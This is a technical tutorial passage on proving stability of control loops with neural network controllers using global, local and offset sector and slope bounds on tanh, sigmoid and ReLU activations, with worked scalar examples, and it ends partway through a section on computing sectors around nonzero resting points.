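# Local sector and slope bounds on activation functions for certifying feedback loops with neural network controllers

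## The feedback loop and the bounds placed on its activation functions

A neural network controller takes the measured state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns the command for its motor. Engineers get such controllers from reinforcement learning or by training a network to imitate an existing controller, and they often test them by simulating the system from many starting points. A stability certificate is a proof that covers a whole region of starting points, including those nobody simulated. Such a proof is hard to find because each neuron has a nonlinear activation function, and a network can have hundreds of neurons. Sector and slope bounds replace each function with a few quadratic inequalities that it satisfies, which a convex optimisation solver can handle. The bounds are called local when the inequalities only have to hold over a limited region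 of states, which makes them much tighter.

### The loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. The basic case is a linear plant in discrete time,

$$x^+ = Ax + Bu, \qquad u = \pi(x),$$

where $x$ is the state now, $x^+$ the state one time step later, $u$ the input and $\pi$ a feedforward neural network. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from exactly this loop. An equilibrium is a state $x_*$ that the loop never leaves once it is there: $x_* = Ax_* + Bu_*$ with $u_* = \pi(x_*)$. The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which the loop converges to $x_*$.

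A one-dimensional loop shows why the region matters. Take $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ with $u = -\tanh(x)$, which is a network with a single neuron. Without control, the state grows by 20% a step. The control input never exceeds 1 in size, so it cannot offset the growth $0.2|x|$ when $|x|$ is large. The two balance where $\tanh(|x|) = 0.2|x|$, which away from zero gives $|x| \approx 4.9995$. The state converges to zero from any start with $|x|$ below this value and diverges from any start above it. The loop is therefore not globally stable, and a correct stability certificate must be restricted to a region.

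With several states the exact region of attraction can have an awkward shape, and the usual compromise is to look for an ellipsoid inside it. The tool is a quadratic Lyapunov function,

$$V(x) = (x - x_*)^\top P (x - x_*),$$

with $P$ a symmetric positive definite matrix. $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and the set $V(x) \le 1$ is an ellipsoid around $x_*$. Suppose $V$ falls at every step from every state in that ellipsoid other than $x_*$ itself. Then a trajectory that starts inside can never get out, and it converges to $x_*$, so the whole ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction. The job is to find a $P$ for which this works, preferably one with a large ellipsoid.

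### Pulling the activations out of the network

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to get a number $v$, the pre-activation. It then applies a scalar nonlinear function $\varphi$, the activation function, and outputs $w = \varphi(v)$. Common choices of $\varphi$ are tanh and ReLU, which is $\max(0, v)$. Everything else in the network is affine (linear plus a constant), so we can write the network as one matrix and a stack of scalar functions.

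Here is a network with three neurons in two layers, for the same plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$. The first layer has pre-activations $v_1 = x + 1$ and $v_2 = x - 1$. The second layer has one neuron with $v_3 = w_1 + w_2$, and the output is $u = -w_3$. Collected into one equation, this is

$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w_i = \tanh(v_i).$$

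The top row gives the control input and the other rows give the pre-activations. The last column holds the biases. A neuron in a later layer takes its input from the $w$'s of the layer before, so $v_3$ has entries under $w_1$ and $w_2$ but none under $x$. Yin and colleagues write the general case similarly as $(u, v) = N(x, w, 1)$ and $w = \phi(v)$, where $\phi$ applies $\varphi$ to each entry of the stacked vector $v$. Their test controllers have two layers of 32 neurons, so $v$ and $w$ have 64 entries each.

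The matrix form computes exactly the same $u$ as the original network. The nonlinearity that makes the analysis difficult appears only in the equations $w_i = \varphi(v_i)$.

At the equilibrium $x_* = 0$, the input $u_*$ is also zero, but two of the three neurons have nonzero values, with pre-activations $v_* = (1, -1, 0)$ and outputs $w_* \approx (0.762, -0.762, 0)$. Subtracting the equilibrium values removes the biases and leaves linear relations between the deviations: $\Delta v_1 = \Delta v_2 = \Delta x$, $\Delta v_3 = \Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2$ and $\Delta u = -\Delta w_3$.

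### Sectors and slope bounds

A quadratic constraint on an activation function is an inequality, quadratic in $v$ and $w$, that every input-output pair of the function satisfies. The oldest example is the sector. A function lies in the global sector $[\alpha, \beta]$ if

$$(\varphi(v) - \alpha v)(\beta v - \varphi(v)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } v.$$

The product is non-negative only when $\varphi(v)$ lies between $\alpha v$ and $\beta v$, which means the graph of $\varphi$ stays between two lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the global sector $[0, 1]$. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* that ReLU lies on the boundary of this sector, following the line of slope 0 for negative inputs and the line of slope 1 for positive ones.

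A local sector uses the same inequality, but the inequality must hold only for $v$ in an interval $[\underline{v}, \bar{v}]$ that contains zero. The bow tie between the two lines is narrower, and the graph may leave it outside the interval. For tanh on $[-2, 2]$, the slope of the lower line can rise from 0 to $\tanh(2)/2 \approx 0.482$, so the local sector is $[0.482, 1]$, about half as wide as the global one.

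A pre-activation interval is a guaranteed lower and upper bound on a neuron's $v$ over a chosen region of states. The standard method first assumes that every first-layer pre-activation stays within a distance $\delta$ of its equilibrium value. This $\delta$ is the region size, which Yin and colleagues write as $\delta_v$. Interval bound propagation then uses interval arithmetic to carry these intervals through the later layers, treating the neurons in each layer as if they varied independently. Increasing $\delta$ enlarges the region but loosens the sectors.

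Both sectors so far have their centre at the origin, which is the wrong place for a neuron that rests somewhere else. The Lyapunov function measures deviations from equilibrium, and the constraints have to do the same. An offset sector therefore puts the centre at the neuron's own equilibrium point $(v_*, \varphi(v_*))$. With $\Delta v = v - v_*$ and $\Delta\varphi = \varphi(v) - \varphi(v_*)$, the condition is

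$$(\Delta\varphi - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta\varphi) \ge 0,$$

either for all $v$ or, for an offset local sector, on an interval that contains $v_*$. The picture is the same bow tie, moved so that its knot sits on the graph at the point where the neuron rests. In the three-neuron network the first neuron needs its knot at $(1, 0.762)$ and the second at $(-1, -0.762)$. The sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-v})$, needs an offset even when the neuron rests at zero. Its value there is 1/2, so at $v = 0$ the uncentred inequality reads $-1/4 \ge 0$, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

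The last kind of bound concerns slopes. A function has slope bound $[m, L]$ on an interval if

$$m \le \frac{\varphi(a) - \varphi(b)}{a - b} \le L$$

for any two distinct points $a$ and $b$ in the interval. In a picture, every chord joining two points of the graph has a slope between $m$ and $L$. A sector restricts only the chords that start at the centre, and a function could zigzag steeply between the two lines of the bow tie without breaking the sector condition. Multiplying out the fraction turns the slope bound into a quadratic constraint as well, with $\varphi(a) - \varphi(b)$ and $a - b$ in place of $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta v$.

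A slope bound applies to more pairs of points than a sector does, but its numbers can be looser. On $[-2, 2]$ the slope bound for tanh is about $[0.07, 1]$, because the curve is nearly flat at the ends, while the sector is $[0.482, 1]$. Unlike a sector, a slope bound can link one neuron's input at this time step to its input at the next, or link two different neurons that share an activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues state that if a function has a global slope bound, the same two numbers give a valid offset sector around every point of its graph. Tanh has slopes between 0 and 1 everywhere, so it lies in the offset sector $[0, 1]$ around any point where the neuron rests.

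### Why a proof for the bounds is a proof for the network

The central idea is to replace the activation functions with inequalities that bound them. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a "constrained" network, in which $w$ may be anything that the constraints permit given $v$. The real network is one of the possibilities, so if the loop is stable for every function inside the bounds, it is stable for the actual one. One can therefore prove stability without analyzing tanh itself.

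The reverse does not hold. A proof may not exist for the bounds because they also admit some other function that the network never implements. In the one-neuron loop, any function in a sector $[\alpha, \beta]$ can be written as $w = \kappa v$, where the gain $\kappa$ may change with $v$ but stays between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The loop then becomes $x^+ = (1.2 - \kappa)x$. The global sector $[0, 1]$ allows $\kappa = 0$, a dead neuron, which makes the state grow by 20% a step. No Lyapunov function can therefore prove stability for this whole sector, although the real loop converges from every start within 4.9995 of zero. If $v$ is restricted to $[-2, 2]$, the gain stays between 0.482 and 1, so the factor $1.2 - \kappa$ stays between 0.2 and 0.718 and the state shrinks at every step.

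This certifies every initial state in $[-2, 2]$. Widening the interval lowers the smallest gain, but the gain stays above the critical value of 0.2 until the interval reaches the true limit of 4.9995, so in this small example the local sector can certify everything up to that limit. For larger networks, the certified region falls short of the true one because the constraints allow every neuron to take its worst gain at the same time. The proof must therefore cover combinations of gains that no state $x$ would produce.

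In a network with many neurons, the solver gives each constraint a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier, and adds the weighted constraints to the change in $V$ over one step. The weighted constraints are never negative for the real network, so if the total is negative for all non-zero deviations of $x$ and $w$, then $V$ must fall. The total is quadratic, so the condition on the unknowns $P$ and $\lambda$ is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition on matrices that a semidefinite programming solver can check.

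Local bounds hold only while each pre-activation is in its interval, so the proof must also show that the pre-activations stay there for every state in the ellipsoid. In the one-neuron loop, this followed directly because $v = x$ and $x$ only shrinks. In general, the proof needs a second set of matrix inequalities.

### Where the method comes from

The problem is much older than neural network control. Lur'e and Postnikov published a paper on the stability of control systems in 1944, and a linear system in a loop with a sector-bounded nonlinearity is called a Lur'e system. Absolute stability theory concerns when such a loop is stable for every nonlinearity in the sector. In *The Circle Criterion and Input-to-State Stability*, Jayawardhana, Logemann and Ryan (2011) cite a count of over 200 papers on the subject by 1968. They stress that the theory's results typically depend on the sector and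 not on the particular shape of the nonlinearity. The three-neuron loop above is a Lur'e system with three nonlinearities instead of one.

A loop that is stable with every constant gain between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is not necessarily stable with every nonlinearity in that sector. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it would be, but Jayawardhana and colleagues explain that this is false in general, although a version in which the gains range over a disc of complex numbers is true. The one-neuron calculation above could use constant gains alone because it has a single state. With more states, checking the constant gains can rule out a sector but cannot show that it is safe.

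The circle criterion is a sufficient test for stability with a single nonlinearity. It uses the Nyquist diagram, which plots the linear part's frequency response in the complex plane. For a sector with $0 < \alpha < \beta$, and a linear part with no poles on the imaginary axis, the plot must avoid the disc whose diameter runs from $-1/\alpha$ to $-1/\beta$ and circle it counterclockwise once for each unstable pole of the linear part. Jayawardhana and colleagues find that the continuous-time transfer function $10/(s^3 + 5s^2 + 4s - 10)$, which has one unstable pole, at $s = 1$, passes the test for the sector $[1.07, 1.5]$. A constant gain $k$ in negative feedback around this plant gives the characteristic polynomial $s^3 + 5s^2 + 4s + 10(k - 1)$, which is stable only for $1 < k < 3$. Any sector that reaches down to 1 or below must therefore fail, including $[0, 1]$, as in the dead-neuron problem.

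Local sectors came into use through the study of actuators that saturate. A motor that delivers at most $u_{\max}$ clips every larger command. With command and output measured in the same units, the clipping function lies in the global sector $[0, 1]$, but if the command never exceeds some $\bar{u} \ge u_{\max}$, the lower sector bound rises to $u_{\max}/\bar{u}$. Pittet, Tarbouriech and Burgat (1997), in *Stability regions for linear systems with saturating controls*, used the circle criterion and the related Popov criterion to find stability regions for such loops, under the heading of absolute stability "with a finite domain". *Analysis of Linear Systems with Saturation using Convex Optimization* (Hindi and Boyd, 1998) contains the lemma that Yin and colleagues later used to check that the first-layer pre-activations stay inside their intervals for every state in an ellipsoid.

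Fazlyab and colleagues used quadratic constraints to verify whether a trained network's output stays in a safe set when its input varies over a given set. This problem is static and has no plant, but they listed closed-loop stability among the further uses of their framework. Yin and colleagues applied quadratic constraints to closed-loop stability in 2020. They combined an offset local sector for each neuron, intervals from interval bound propagation, a quadratic Lyapunov function and the Hindi–Boyd lemma, and tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on the steering of a car at 28 m/s.

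The pendulum is nonlinear because its gravity term contains $\sin\theta$. They handled this with a sector bound too, writing $\sin\theta$ as $\theta$ minus the remainder $\theta - \sin\theta$. For angles up to 0.73 rad, the remainder lies in the sector $[0, 0.087]$, so they could include it in the analysis as another bounded nonlinearity, alongside the 64 neurons and the motor's torque limit of 0.7 Nm.

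## Testing first whether a global sector can work

Local sectors require a separate interval for every neuron and a proof that the neurons stay inside those intervals. The global sector requires neither, and when it works it proves convergence from every initial state, so it makes sense to try it first. For tanh and ReLU, however, it often cannot work, and a single eigenvalue computation can usually show this.

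### Switching the neurons off

The global sector $[0, 1]$ fails for whole networks, as it does for the one-neuron loop, because it allows dead neurons. If all the neurons are dead and the controller acts on the plant only through them, the plant gets no feedback, so it has to be stable on its own. Controllers are often needed because the plant is unstable, so this requirement rules out many certificates.

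The same conclusion follows from the inequality that the solver works with. The certificate requires

$$V(x^+) - V(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\Delta w_i - \alpha_i \Delta v_i)(\beta_i \Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) < 0$$

for every non-zero combination of deviations $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$. Put $\alpha_i = 0$ and $\Delta w = 0$. Every term in the sum vanishes, whatever the multipliers are, and what remains is

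$$\Delta x^\top (A^\top P A - P)\,\Delta x < 0.$$

A positive definite $P$ with this property exists only if all eigenvalues of $A$ lie strictly inside the unit circle, whatever multipliers are chosen. An offset sector with a lower slope of zero has the same limitation, because the input then stays at its equilibrium value $u_*$ and the deviations still evolve according to $A$.

If every neuron in even one layer of a feedforward network has a lower slope of zero, the bounds allow all of that layer's output deviations to be zero. All later deviations are then zero too, and the controller doesn't respond to the state. Certifying a loop with an unstable plant therefore requires at least one neuron with a positive lower slope in every layer.

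In *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result for a linear controller and a plant modelled by a recurrent neural network (one whose state feeds back into it). The LMI for the global sector has a solution only if two linear loops are stable, one with all activations replaced by zero and one with all activations replaced by the identity. The two loops must also share a quadratic Lyapunov function. They call the global condition "often too conservative to be of practical use", and give controllers with integral action as an example. An integrator adds up past errors and keeps its value when its input is zero, so it contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

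Not every neuron needs a local bound. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) assigns each neuron a number $h \ge 1$ that sets the lower bound on its activation's slope to $1 - 1/h$. The bound is zero and holds everywhere when $h = 1$, but at $h = 2$ it is 0.5, which for tanh holds only for $|v|$ up to about 0.88. Only the neurons that need a local bound to make the control design feasible have $h > 1$, and the others can keep the global one. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) uses a similar parameter for each neuron and describes the same trade-off, in which raising the parameter relaxes the design conditions but shrinks the region of stability.

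### A loop with no global proof

Take the loop

$$x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(x).$$

This is the one-neuron loop from the previous section with both the growth and the control halved. With $\tanh(x) = sx$ it becomes $x^+ = (1.1 - 0.5s)x$, so the gain $s$ must again stay above 0.2, and the global sector again fails.

On the interval $|x| \le r$, the gain cannot fall below $\alpha = \tanh(r)/r$. The largest factor by which the state can change in one step is then $1.1 - 0.5\alpha$:

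| $r$ | lower slope $\alpha$ | largest factor per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.934 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.975 |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.19998 | 1.00001 |

The smallest factor is 0.6, at $s = 1$, so the state never changes sign. As before, the certificate works for every $r$ below about 4.9995, where the lower slope falls to 0.2.

The certificate holds right up to the boundary of the true region of attraction. The lower line of the sector meets the graph of tanh at $x = r$, so the neuron actually has the sector's worst gain at the edge of the interval. When that gain reaches 0.2, the edge point satisfies $x^+ = x$, so it is a second equilibrium, and a state that starts there never returns to zero.

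Could a better description of tanh prove stability for all $x$? It could not, and neither could a different controller with the same input limit. Consider any loop $x^+ = ax + u$ with $a > 1$ and $|u| \le M$. Whatever the controller does,

$$|x^+| - \frac{M}{a-1} \;\ge\; a|x| - M - \frac{M}{a-1} \;=\; a\left(|x| - \frac{M}{a-1}\right).$$

Once $|x|$ exceeds $M/(a-1)$, the excess grows by a factor of at least $a$ at every step. Here $a = 1.1$ and $M = 0.5$, so the limit is 5. The tanh controller reaches 4.9995, so a better controller could gain almost nothing.

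With several states, the same argument applies along an unstable direction. If $q^\top A = a q^\top$ with $|a| > 1$, then $z = q^\top x$ obeys $z^+ = az + q^\top B u$, and a bounded input cannot bring $z$ back once $|z|$ is too large. A bounded input therefore cannot stabilise the system globally if $A$ has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle.

*Global stabilization of linear discrete-time-systems with bounded feedback* (Yang et al., 1997) proves that a bounded feedback law can stabilise a linear plant globally if and only if some feedback without an input limit can stabilise the plant and $A$ has no eigenvalue outside the unit circle. The paper builds the controllers from saturation functions, for instance as a neural network with a single hidden layer. Its result is the discrete-time version of the one in *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*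 (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1994), where the corresponding eigenvalue condition is that none has a positive real part.

These theorems apply to networks with bounded outputs, such as tanh or sigmoid networks, and to any network whose commands pass through an actuator limit. A ReLU network without such a limit can produce arbitrarily large control inputs and can stabilise an unstable plant from any initial state.

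### A loop that is globally stable and still fails

Now change the plant so that it neither grows nor decays without control:

$$x^+ = x - 0.5\tanh(x).$$

For every $x \ne 0$ the factor $1 - 0.5\tanh(x)/x$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so the state converges to zero from any initial value. The global sector still allows $s = 0$, which gives $x^+ = x$. A nonzero state then does not converge to zero, so the strict inequality has no solution.

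A local sector works on every finite interval, because $\tanh(r)/r$ is positive for every finite $r$. The guaranteed rate gets worse as the interval grows. For $r = 10$, the largest factor is 0.95 and the state is guaranteed to halve within 14 steps. For $r = 100$, the factor is 0.995 and the state is only guaranteed to halve within 139 steps. The real loop is also slow far from zero, because the control input there is at most 0.5 in size, so the state needs about 100 steps to get from 100 to 50.

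It also explains why a sharper global bound on tanh would not make the strict certificate work. The function $V = x^2$ falls at every step, but for large $|x|$ it falls by only about $|x|$, while the strict matrix inequality requires a decrease proportional to $x^2$. The strict certificate would prove exponential convergence at a single rate from every starting point, and this loop does not have that property.

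If the solver enforces only "$\le 0$" instead of "$< 0$", the global sector passes the test. With $V = x^2$ and a multiplier of 1, the total is $-0.75w^2$, which shows only that $|x|$ does not grow. Proving convergence also requires knowing that $\tanh(x)$ is zero only at $x = 0$, which the sector bound does not imply. Yin and colleagues allow solving the non-strict version, but then check whether the constraint is active.

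Global stability is possible with an eigenvalue on the unit circle, but not guaranteed. *Further results on saturated globally stabilizing linear state feedback control laws* (Yang, Stoorvogel and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-state example whose plant is a pure rotation. The feedback $u = -1.6x_1 - 2.5x_2$, clipped to $[-1, 1]$, stabilises the origin locally. From $(2/3, -4/3)$, however, the input is always at one of its limits and the state returns to its starting point every four steps, so no correct method can certify a region that contains this orbit.

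ReLU networks can also fail because separate sectors cannot express a relation between neurons. The controller $u = -0.5\max(0, x) + 0.5\max(0, -x)$ equals $u = -0.5x$, so with the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ it gives $x^+ = 0.6x$ everywhere. The global sector allows both neurons to be off at once, which never happens for $x \neq 0$, and the growth factor is then 1.1. Shrinking the interval does not help, because both neurons are at their kink when $x = 0$. Any interval around the kink contains part of the flat piece, so the lower slope remains zero.

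### When a global sector is enough

The zero-gain objection doesn't apply to a stable plant, which converges even without control. In the loop $x^+ = 0.9x - 0.5\tanh(x)$, each step multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9 for every gain in $[0, 1]$, so the global sector proves convergence from any initial state.

A stable plant is not sufficient by itself, though. One problem is that the sector allows the gain to change from step to step. Take the plant

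$$x_1^+ = x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = -0.9x_1 + 1.8x_2 + u, \qquad u = -3.6\tanh(x_2).$$

The plant is stable, and so is the closed loop when tanh is replaced by any constant gain in $[0, 1]$, because both eigenvalues have modulus below 1. But if the gain alternates between 0 and 1, the matrix for two successive steps has an eigenvalue of about $-4.87$, and the state grows without bound. No single quadratic Lyapunov function can therefore decrease under both gains, so the global certificate fails.

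Another problem comes from neurons that push the input in opposite directions. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write a clipped linear feedback as two ReLU neurons,

$$u = 1 - \max(0, 1.5x + 1) + \max(0, 1.5x - 1),$$

which equals $-1.5x$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$. Put this controller on the stable plant $x^+ = 0.8x + u$. The real loop converges from every start. With a separate offset sector $[0, 1]$ for each ReLU, the first neuron may be off while the second is fully on, which gives $u = +1.5x$ and a growth factor of 2.3. If we instead treat the clipping function as a single activation in the sector $[0, 1]$, the factor stays between $-0.7$ and $0.8$, and the global certificate works. The controller is the same function in both cases, so a failure can come purely from how one writes the network down.

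Leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller positive slope $\ell$ for negative ones. Its global sector is $[\ell, 1]$, which excludes the zero function and can be enough to certify the loop even when the plant is unstable. Calafiore and El Ghaoui certify a controller with $\ell = 0.5$ on the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$. Their controllers are "implicit", meaning that hidden neurons may feed into one another within a single time step, so the hidden values solve a fixed-point equation. Ordinary feedforward networks are a special case.

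The arithmetic is simplest without the hidden feedback, when the controller is $u = -0.7\varphi(x) + 0.7\varphi(-x)$. With gains $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two neurons, the loop factor is $1.2 - 0.7(s_1 + s_2)$, which lies between $-0.2$ and $0.5$ when both gains lie in $[0.5, 1]$. The lowest total gain is $1.4\ell$, which must exceed 0.2 to keep the loop factor below 1, so any leak $\ell$ above $1/7 \approx 0.143$ is enough. An ordinary ReLU, with $\ell = 0$, would fail the test.

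The global sector also makes the performance bound loose in the version with hidden feedback. Calafiore and El Ghaoui measure performance with a discounted sum of squared states and inputs. They certify an upper bound of $1.3006x_0^2$ on this sum, while its exact value is $1.0744x_0^2$. To the digits they print, the bound equals the sum for a loop in which both neurons always have slope 0.5. This never happens away from zero, because whenever one neuron has a positive input, the other has a negative one.

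A linear path beside the neurons can also help. In the paper's notation, the controller is $u = Ky + V\eta$, where $y$ is the measurement, $\eta$ is the vector of neuron outputs and $K$ is a matrix that bypasses the neurons. Switching the neurons off leaves $u = Ky$, so the loop passes the global test if $K$ alone stabilises the plant, even when the plant itself is unstable. For example, on the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$, the controller $u = -0.3x - 0.2\tanh(x)$ has the same slope at zero as $-0.5\tanh(x)$, but its loop factor stays between 0.6 and 0.8, so the certificate is global.

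However, the controller must actually contain the linear path. Writing $\tanh(v) = v - q(v)$ does not supply one, because the remainder $q$ also lies in the sector $[0, 1]$, which allows $q(v) = v$, and that choice cancels the linear term. An actuator limit has a similar effect. If the motor clips the command at 0.5, the linear path cannot contribute more than that, and the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ again cannot be stabilized from beyond $|x| = 5$. Calafiore and El Ghaoui likewise note that their LMIs are global because the sectors are global, but that an unstable plant with hard input limits needs a regional argument.

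### A test to apply before any computation

The following check uses only the plant matrices, the weights and the type of activation.

1. Replace each activation by its smallest global slope, which is 0 for tanh, sigmoid and ReLU and $\ell$ for leaky ReLU. With zero slopes and state feedback, the loop matrix is $A + BK$, or simply $A$ if there is no linear path.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue modulus of that matrix. If it is above 1, the global sector cannot work. If $A$ itself has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle and the input has a limit, no other method can give a global proof either, and the only question is how large a region to certify.
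3. If the modulus is exactly 1, the strict certificate cannot work, but the real loop may still be globally stable. Local sectors may then cover a large region.
4. If it is below 1, repeat the calculation with all activations at their largest slope (1 for tanh and ReLU, 1/4 for sigmoid), and with mixed choices where neurons oppose one another. Any modulus of 1 or more rules out the global sector. If none turns up, run the global LMI, since this test can only rule a sector out.

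A certificate with the global sector would fail for both examples of Yin and colleagues. With their parameters, the pendulum linearised about the upright position and sampled every 0.02 s has an eigenvalue of about 1.03. The motor is limited to 0.7 Nm, and in the linearised model no controller can recover the pendulum from rest beyond about 0.95 rad, where gravity's torque equals that limit. The car has no eigenvalue outside the unit circle, but it has a double eigenvalue at exactly 1, because nothing in the uncontrolled car corrects its heading or its position in the lane. Unlike the pendulum's motor, bounded steering could in principle stabilise the linear model globally.

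## Computing a local sector for tanh, sigmoid and ReLU

A local sector depends on the activation function, the neuron's pre-activation $v_*$ at equilibrium, and an interval $[l, u]$ containing $v_*$. Interval bound propagation computes $l$ and $u$. Finding the sector is then a problem in one variable, with an exact formula for ReLU and a nearly exact one for tanh and sigmoid.

### Chords from the centre

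Draw a straight line from the centre $(v_*, \varphi(v_*))$ to some other point on the graph. Its slope is

$$s(v) = \frac{\varphi(v) - \varphi(v_*)}{v - v_*}.$$

Since $\Delta\varphi = s(v)\,\Delta v$, the sector condition turns into

$$(s(v) - \alpha)(\beta - s(v))\,\Delta v^2 \ge 0,$$

which holds exactly when $\alpha \le s(v) \le \beta$. The tightest sector therefore has the smallest chord slope on $[l, u]$ as its $\alpha$ and the largest as its $\beta$. At $v = v_*$ the fraction is undefined, and the derivative $\varphi'(v_*)$ takes its place if there is one.

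A smaller $\alpha$ or a larger $\beta$ is also valid, but less tight. Code should therefore round $\alpha$ down and $\beta$ up. For example, $\tanh(1) = 0.76159\ldots$, so rounding to the nearest three digits gives 0.762, which is slightly too large for a lower slope.

For a smooth activation, both slopes approach $\varphi'(v_*)$ as the interval shrinks, so the sector narrows to the tangent line and the analysis becomes nearly that of the linearised loop. If that loop is stable, the certificate works on some region, possibly a very small one. This argument can fail for ReLU because of its kink at zero.

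### Tanh around zero

For tanh with $v_* = 0$, the chord slope is $\tanh(v)/v$. It is the same for $v$ and $-v$, and it falls as $|v|$ grows, because for $v > 0$ its derivative has the sign of $2v - \sinh(2v)$, which is negative. On $[-r, r]$ the smallest slope is therefore at the ends and the largest is the derivative at zero:

$$\alpha = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}, \qquad \beta = 1.$$

| $r$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | width $\beta - \alpha$ |
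| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 1 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 1 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.800 |

For small $r$, the sector's width is about $r^2/3$, so halving $r$ cuts the width to about a quarter. In their pendulum example, Yin and colleagues let the first-layer pre-activations vary by up to 0.1 on either side of zero. This gives a sector of about $[0.9967, 1]$, so the first layer is almost linear over that range.

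If the interval contains zero but is not symmetric, the endpoint farther from zero determines the lower sector bound $\alpha$ for tanh. On $[-1, 2]$ the sector is $[0.482, 1]$, the same as on $[-2, 2]$.

When the interval crosses zero, *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) uses the bound $-|v| \le \tanh(v) \le |v|$ instead of this sector. This is the sector $[-1, 1]$, which allows the output to have the opposite sign to $v$. The bound alone cannot prove that the loop $x^+ = 1.2x - \tanh(x)$ is stable, because it also allows a gain of $-1$, which would give $x^+ = 2.2x$.

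Formulas also exist for intervals entirely on one side of zero, with the centre still at the origin. On $[1, 2]$, the chord slopes of tanh fall from 0.762 at 1 to 0.482 at 2. Fazlyab and colleagues give $\alpha = \tanh(u)/u$ and $\beta = \tanh(l)/l$ for all such intervals, but on $[-2, -1]$ this returns $\alpha = 0.762$ and $\beta = 0.482$, so the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) lists both orderings. The error doesn't affect the quadratic constraint, since swapping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leaves the product unchanged. It does affect code that uses $\alpha$ alone as the smallest gain, for instance to check whether a layer can go dead.

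### Why a neuron away from zero needs the offset form

These one-sided formulas can help bound a network's output, but they do not suit a stability proof because the neuron's resting point is away from the origin when they apply.

Take a tanh neuron that rests at $v_* = 1$ and give it the sector $[0.482, 1]$ around the origin. This is a true statement about tanh on $[-2, 2]$. At the equilibrium, however, the neuron adds

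$$\lambda\,(0.762 - 0.482)(1 - 0.762) \approx 0.067\lambda$$

to the total that the certificate needs to be negative away from equilibrium and zero at it. The Lyapunov function does not change at the equilibrium, and no other neuron's term can be negative there, because every constraint holds for the real network. The only way out is $\lambda = 0$, which throws the constraint away. An offset sector avoids the problem because its term is zero at the resting point by construction.

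A non-zero resting point usually comes from biases, as in the three-neuron network. Even without biases, a non-zero equilibrium state $x_*$ usually produces one, because the first-layer pre-activations are then $W^1 x_*$, where $W^1$ is the first weight matrix.

Many papers avoid the issue by leaving the biases out. Yin and colleagues state their theorem for offset sectors, but they set the biases of the pendulum network to zero during training so that the equilibrium is at the origin. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also writes the constraint around a general resting point and then assumes zero biases. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for wind turbines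 that support the grid frequency, and omits biases from the start. Leaving out the biases simplifies the work for tanh but makes the controller somewhat less flexible, and the drawback is much greater for ReLU.

### Tanh around another point

The slope of a chord is the average of the derivative over the interval it spans. The derivative of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2(v)$, which peaks at zero and decreases on both sides. These two facts determine the shape of $s(v)$.

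Let $v_* > 0$ and move $v$ to the right, away from the centre. The stretch takes in smaller and smaller derivatives, so the average falls. Now move $v$ to the left instead. The derivative is larger there, so the average rises, and it goes on rising for a while after $v$ has passed zero. It stops at the point $t$ where the derivative has dropped to the average:

$$\varphi'(t) = \frac{\varphi(v_*) - \varphi(t)}{v_* - t}.$$

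At $t$ the chord from the centre is tangent to the graph. Farther left, the derivative is below the average and pulls it down.

Read from left to right, $s(v)$ therefore climbs to a single peak at $t$ and declines from there on. A function with one peak takes its smallest value on an interval at one of the two ends, so

$$\alpha = \min\big(s(l),\, s(u)\big).$$

For $v_* > 0$, the largest slope is $\beta = s(t)$ if $t$ lies in the interval. Otherwise $l$ lies to the right of $t$, and $\beta = s(l)$. The case $v_* < 0$ is symmetric, with $t$ positive and $\beta = s(u)$ if $t > u$. If an end of the interval coincides with $v_*$, the derivative replaces the chord slope at that end.

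Take $v_* = 1$ on $[0, 2]$. The slopes at the ends are

$$s(0) = \tanh(1) \approx 0.762, \qquad s(2) = \tanh(2) - \tanh(1) \approx 0.202.$$

The tangent point is at $t \approx -0.458$, outside the interval, so the sector is about $[0.202, 0.762]$. Other intervals around the same centre give:

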